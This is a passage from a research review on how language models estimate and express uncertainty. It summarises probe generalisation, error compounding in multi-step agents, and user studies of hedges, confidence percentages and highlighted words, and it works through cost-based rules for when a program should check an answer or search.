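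But independence doesn't guarantee accuracy. In those Gemma experiments, the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well than average token probability did. Both evaluations also depend on the same training. If many documents give the engineer's birth year as 1961 and all of them are wrong, the model will probably answer 1961 and then rate that answer highly.

For a developer, the practical issue is whether a probe still works on questions unlike those it learned from. Orgad and colleagues' 2025 work on this subject has supporters on both sides. Simhi and colleagues cite it as evidence that probes can find correct knowledge behind a wrong answer, while Yona and colleagues cite it as evidence that truthfulness probes generalise poorly. The two readings are compatible, and the other experiments suggest that the outcome depends on how far the probe has to travel:

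- *To a new prompt.* In *HACK*, probes trained on one style of prompt lost less than 5% when the researchers applied them to another style, with the same model and questions.
- *To a similar set of questions.* In *Too Consistent to Detect*, moving between trivia and science cost about 0.06 in AUROC on self-consistent errors, on average, and 0.12 in the worst case.
- *To a distant subject.* In the forecasting experiments of Yax and colleagues, the trained confidence fell back on consistency.

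Yona and colleagues doubt that any single representation of truth covers the long tail of obscure facts, and this pattern gives them some support. A probe can still be useful if it works for only one subject. A company whose assistant answers questions about medicines could train a probe on answers about medicines marked right or wrong, but it would have to repeat the work for each new subject.

Simhi and colleagues compared several ways of preventing errors. Prompts were the least effective against confident errors, methods based on the model's certainty did better, and probes did best. The choice of training examples also mattered, since raising the share of confident errors in a probe's training data to 65% improved on the other methods by a further 1% to 5%.

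### Answers that depend on many steps

Almost all of this evidence concerns short answers. An AI agent that writes a program or researches a report may take dozens of steps, and an error in any of them can ruin the result. If each of 20 steps has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the whole task succeeds only 36% of the time. If the agent is slightly overconfident and gives each step a 99% chance, multiplying its estimates gives the whole task an 82% chance. An error of four points per step, which would pass as good calibration on a trivia test, becomes an error of 46 points for the whole task.

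Real steps aren't independent, and agents can notice and repair mistakes, so the true figure could be higher. A confident early error can also do more damage than the calculation accounts for, because later steps build on it and are consistent with it. Repeating only those later steps reproduces the same result. Rerunning the whole task would reveal the error only if the agent didn't repeat it.

Yona and colleagues point out that benchmarks for agents usually judge only the final result, which rewards an agent that reaches the right answer by luck. They want evaluators to penalise poor judgment along the way, such as accepting a source that conflicts with something the agent knows. That rule works only if what the agent thinks it knows is right. When an agent is confidently wrong, a source that contradicts it may be its best chance of discovering the error, and an agent trained to trust its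 own confidence would dismiss that source.

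## What do people and programs do with a stated uncertainty?

A user who sees a hedge can look the answer up, and an agent that has low confidence in a step can check it before going on. Stating uncertainty is useful only if it improves such decisions. In experiments, hedges and confidence scores changed what people did, but often only slightly and sometimes for the worse. A program with a fixed threshold acts on every score according to its rule, so an inflated score can do more damage in a program than when a person reads it.

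### Judging answers by their explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell from a model's prose whether it is right. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Each of 301 participants read the models' explanations for 40 answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, measured by the probability of the chosen letter for multiple-choice questions and by P(True) for trivia.

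In the first experiment, people saw whatever explanation the model wrote by default. In the second, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. Each cell gives the calibration error (ECE) and then the AUROC:

| Model | Its own confidence | People, default explanations | People, wording matched to confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 / 0.751 | 0.264 / 0.589 | 0.150 / 0.694 |
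| PaLM 2 | 0.154 / 0.746 | 0.291 / 0.602 | 0.225 / 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 / 0.781 | 0.165 / 0.593 | 0.111 / 0.689 |

With default explanations, people were only a little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the exam questions, they were also badly overconfident in the models. On trivia, their calibration was nearly as good as GPT-4o mini's, partly because the model's confidence was too low.

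Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at judging whether an answer was correct. People's AUROC averaged 0.54 with long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words depending on the model, and 0.57 when they saw only a nine-word statement of the answer and the model's confidence.

The last column of the table is simulated, because nobody used a system whose wording followed its confidence throughout. The researchers showed each answer with varying degrees of doubt, then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence. They also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all possible cut-offs, the figures for GPT-3.5 were 0.203 and 0.649, a smaller improvement.

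Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge when to trust it, but didn't change the accuracy of their own answers to the exam questions. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Recognising a doubtful answer helps a person answer correctly only if they have another way to find the right answer.

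### What a hedge changes

In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim and colleagues, 2024), 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. The first of these groups saw answers without hedges. For the second, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for the third, half began with an impersonal one, such as "It's unclear, but it seems". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

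| Group | Agreed with the AI | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

Only the first-person hedges had a statistically significant effect on overall agreement and accuracy. People who never saw the AI's answers did slightly better still, and they took less time than those who saw answers without hedges.

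Random hedges could help because people agreed too readily with an unreliable system, so almost anything that made them check helped. A first-person hedge on the answer raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 92.9% to 89.2% when the AI was right. On these rough figures, hedging at random would reduce overall accuracy once the system was right more than about 70% of the time.

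First-person and impersonal hedges also seem to have had different effects. When the system gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw hedges and 32.8% in the impersonal group. First-person hedges may therefore have made people warier of the whole system, while impersonal ones affected only the answers they were attached to. But people in the first-person group were also less willing to use the system again, averaging 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 in the group without hedges.

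Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of advice for designers, recommends first-person hedges based on this experiment. It warns that such measures can backfire and that developers should test them with their actual users. That warning applies even to one of the page's own examples, "I am 60% confident that…", because Kim and colleagues tested phrases rather than percentages.

Small differences in phrasing can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 25 people decided whether they would rely on answers that began with different phrases. Only 4% relied on one that began "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's". The share was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% for "I'm quite sure it's". If a model has an intrinsic confidence of 0.6, few phrases would lead people to rely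 on its answer about 60% of the time, and a slightly different phrase would change that rate considerably.

### Errors without a hedge

People still accept some of an AI's errors even when it hedges only those errors. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers who knew the right answers added hedges only to an AI partner's mistakes. People's acceptance of the mistakes fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct turns did not change significantly (79% to 74%).

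No real system has such knowledge, so the researchers also tried hedges based on the system's own uncertainty. Acceptance of the errors these hedges missed rose from 56% to 62%, though the rise could be chance. If the rise is real, people had begun to treat the absence of a hedge as a sign that the answer was safe. This would be a serious problem for faithful models, because they state their self-consistent errors without a hedge, and users have more reason to believe those errors when the model's hedges are reliable elsewhere.

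### Numbers, labels and highlighted words

People disagree about what a confidence percentage measures, even though it looks more precise than a phrase. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them replies marked with confidence levels such as 85%. Some took the percentage as the chance that the reply was right. Others took it as the share of the reply that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer. Several switched between interpretations during the interview.

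The researchers then compared percentages, labels, cautious wording and sources in an experiment with 5,151 people, using questions about gardening, maths and medicine. These indicators slightly changed how people saw the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the reply was right. People were sceptical of medical replies whichever indicator they saw. In a separate survey of 1,000 American users, most said they checked AI replies at least some of the time, mainly by looking for other information or reading the sources. Few seem to rely mainly on the system's stated confidence to check a reply.

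Frequencies may be easier to use than other formats. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) compared four ways of presenting a model's uncertainty. A calibrated frequency, something like "right in 7 of 10 such cases", helped people adjust their reliance to the model's confidence. People still relied too much on wrong recommendations with all four formats.

Explaining an AI's uncertainty may add little to simply stating it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), some people saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, some saw an explanation of its verdict, and some saw neither. The three groups were almost equally confident in their decisions, at 5.7 to 5.8 out of 7, and reported almost the same reliance. People were more confident when the AI was more certain, but only by 0.2 to 0.4 points.

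All these displays attach one message to a whole reply. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested more detailed displays on 192 people, who answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini. Half of the model's answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty, and the others saw one of three displays:

- *A single score.* A red bar showed the model's stated uncertainty about the whole reply. People became less confident in their own answers but didn't agree with the AI any more often.
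- *Scored arguments.* A diagram showed the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a score. People again became less confident. They also did fewer internet searches and checked fewer links.
- *Shaded words.* The less probable a word was, the redder its background. People agreed with the AI more often.

None of the displays reliably improved people's accuracy. The effect of the shading is the most surprising, since it was meant to encourage caution. One possible reason is that most words in a fluent reply have high probabilities, so the reply looks mostly safe. Token probabilities also reflect doubt about wording, which matters little to someone with a medical question. The three displays used different estimates of uncertainty and different levels of detail, so the experiment can't show which of the two caused the differences in their effects.

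Highlighting can work if it marks something the user has to act on. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier finding that programmers finished their tasks faster when the system highlighted the code they were likely to need to edit.

### Doubt about the case or about the system

None of these displays shows why the system is uncertain, though the reason may affect what people should do. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a study of AI systems that prescribe medicines, gave clinicians two scenarios. The uncertainty was aleatoric in one (it lay in the case itself) and epistemic in the other (the system lacked knowledge). The clinicians didn't see these terms, but 59.8% thought the scenarios required fundamentally different approaches to reviewing the case, and 22.7% would have reviewed both the same way.

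The clinicians also wanted different output depending on the source of the uncertainty. When the case itself was uncertain, 71.0% preferred a summary of the competing options and 15.3% preferred the system to abstain. When the system lacked knowledge, 36.9% wanted the options and 46.9% wanted it to abstain. These are stated preferences, and clinicians might behave differently in practice, but the results support classifying uncertainty by the response it calls for, as Kirchhof and colleagues would prefer.

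The wording of a hedge can unintentionally suggest why an AI is uncertain. When Kim and colleagues asked participants why the AI had expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of those who saw first-person hedges blamed the system's limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal ones. The impersonal group more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information. If a model outputs "it's unclear" when it merely lacks a fact, users could therefore think that nobody knows the answer.

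### Naming the doubtful step

A 40% score on a proof tells the reader to be careful but not where to look. *Diagnostic Uncertainty* describes a way to train models to say what they are unsure about, as in "I don't know how to find the length of side AB". By its definition, a model is uncertain about X if

1. its answers improve significantly when someone tells it X, and
2. X comes earliest in its reasoning.

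Suppose a model solves a geometry problem in four out of ten attempts. If it is told the length of AB, it succeeds in nine. If it is told a theorem it was already using correctly, it still succeeds in four, so it isn't uncertain about the theorem. Telling it the area of the triangle might also raise the score to nine, but the model needs AB to work out the area, so the diagnosis is uncertainty about AB, which comes first. If the diagnosis didn't have to come first, the final answer would nearly always qualify, because being told the answer helps any model that sometimes gets it wrong.

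In training, the model generates several descriptions of its uncertainty, and those that meet both conditions become examples for the next round. The researchers tested the trained model by giving it the information it had described as missing. Its descriptions led to 8% higher accuracy and a 20% greater reduction in the entropy of the answers than descriptions obtained by prompting alone.

The definition has an advantage over faithful hedging because it doesn't require the model's answers to vary. If a model gets AB wrong in the same way every time, the correct length would still improve its answers, so the definition counts the model as uncertain about AB. However, the model may not be able to learn to name AB in such a case, since its own attempts wouldn't reveal the problem. The test also measures whether a description helps the model, but the same description may not help a reader who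 can't find the length of AB either. *U-Lens* (2026) instead aims to help readers locate, evaluate and respond to doubts in long replies.

### Doubts that percentages leave out

Some professional doubts would remain even if every relevant fact were known. *Beyond Quantification* (Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a doctor deciding whether to document possible domestic abuse and a teacher judging whether something is culturally sensitive. Delacroix and colleagues argue that percentages can't express such doubts, and that putting these doubts into words is part of how a profession makes sense of a case. They want professional communities to work out together how AI systems should communicate different kinds of uncertainty, instead of leaving developers to optimise a score.

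The doctor faces two questions. Whether abuse took place is a matter of fact, so a probability makes sense, however hard it is to estimate. Whether to record the suspicion also depends on who might read the record, what could happen to the patient and what the doctor owes her. If a system rated the note "70% appropriate", no later event could show whether that figure was accurate, and it would make a value judgment look like a forecast.

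The argument is therefore convincing for doubts that no outcome could settle. It is less convincing for the factual part of a case, where the doctor may well want a percentage. The proposed wording, which a profession would agree on, is also harder to check than a probability, and a program can't compare it with a threshold.

### When a program should check

A program needs a rule for turning confidence into action. Suppose that checking an answer costs 2, an undetected error costs 20, and a check always finds and corrects an error. If the answer has a probability p of being right, using it unchecked costs 20 · (1 − p) on average. The program should therefore check whenever

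20 · (1 − p) > 2, which means p < 0.9

Now suppose the model says it is 95% sure of a group of answers, but only 60% of them are right. The program skips the check and loses 0.4 × 20 = 8 per answer on average, four times the cost of checking. The table applies the rule to a hundred such answers with different confidence figures attached:

| Confidence attached to the answers | Checks | Cost of checks | Cost of errors | Total |
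|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 on all 100 | 0 | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| 0.6 on all 100 | 100 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 0.95 on 40 (38 right), 0.37 on 60 (22 right) | 60 | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| 1 on the 60 right answers, 0 on the 40 wrong ones | 40 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Removing the overconfidence accounts for most of the reduction. Even a constant 0.6, which can't separate right answers from wrong ones, cuts the total from 800 to 200. The scores in the third row have an AUROC of 0.79, which is typical of published methods, and lower the total by another 40. Better discrimination would lower it further, but matters much less here than removing the overconfidence because each check adds little to the total.

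The figure also doesn't have to be exact, as long as it falls on the correct side of the threshold. For the engineer's birth year, the intrinsic confidence (0.6) and the reliability (0.4) are both below 0.9, so a faithful model would lead the program to check. If a check cost 10, the threshold would be 0.5, and a faithful model, still reporting 0.6, would lead the program to skip a check it should have made.

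Real checks sometimes fail, and a program may have other options. Suppose a search costs 2 but corrects only half of all errors, while a human reviewer costs 5 and corrects them all. The average costs are then

- 20 · (1 − p) for using the answer as it is;
- 2 + 10 · (1 − p) for searching;
- 5 for handing the answer over.

The program should use the answer when p is above 0.8, search when it is between 0.7 and 0.8, and call the reviewer when it is below 0.7. If leaving the task undone costs less than any of these, it should stop.

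A confidence score alone isn't always enough to choose the right option. If a question is ambiguous, like the one about the film's release date, a search won't reveal what the user meant, so the program should ask. This is another reason to state the source of the doubt. The program that applies the rule also has to receive the score. Gemma's internal confidence influences whether it answers, but outside software can use such a signal only if a developer passes it on, for example with Self-REF's confidence tokens.

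### Agents that search too often

Yona and colleagues argue that agents with search tools still need confidence estimates. In their view, the tools solve only a storage problem, since the model no longer has to remember every fact. The agent still has to decide when to search and what to believe, which they call a control problem. They cite four papers from 2025 and 2026 (by Lin, Qian, Xu, Yan and their colleagues) as evidence that search agents don't recognise what they already know and systematically overuse their tools.

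Under the first rule above, searching for a fact that the model gets right 99% of the time costs 2 to avoid an average loss of 0.2. An agent that does this at every step of a long task wastes a lot of time and money. Yona and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the harness, the software around the model that runs the tools and passes on their results. If the harness has no measure of the model's uncertainty, it has to use crude rules, such as always searching for certain types of question.

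Some of the overuse of search may be a reasonable response to poor confidence estimates. In the table, checking all hundred answers cost 200, while trusting an inflated confidence of 95% cost 800. A developer who knows that a model is overconfident has good reason to make it search more than its stated confidence would suggest. Agents would waste fewer searches if the estimates were better.

On benchmarks that score only the final answer, an agent that looks up everything can have a low error rate even if it can't tell which questions it could answer without searching. This shows only when a search fails or returns something unexpected. Yona and colleagues therefore also want evaluators to penalise searches for facts the agent could have supplied without them. Evaluators could do this by deducting points for each search and testing the model beforehand without tools to find out what it can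 answer. They would have to repeat that test for every model, since one model may need a search that another doesn't.
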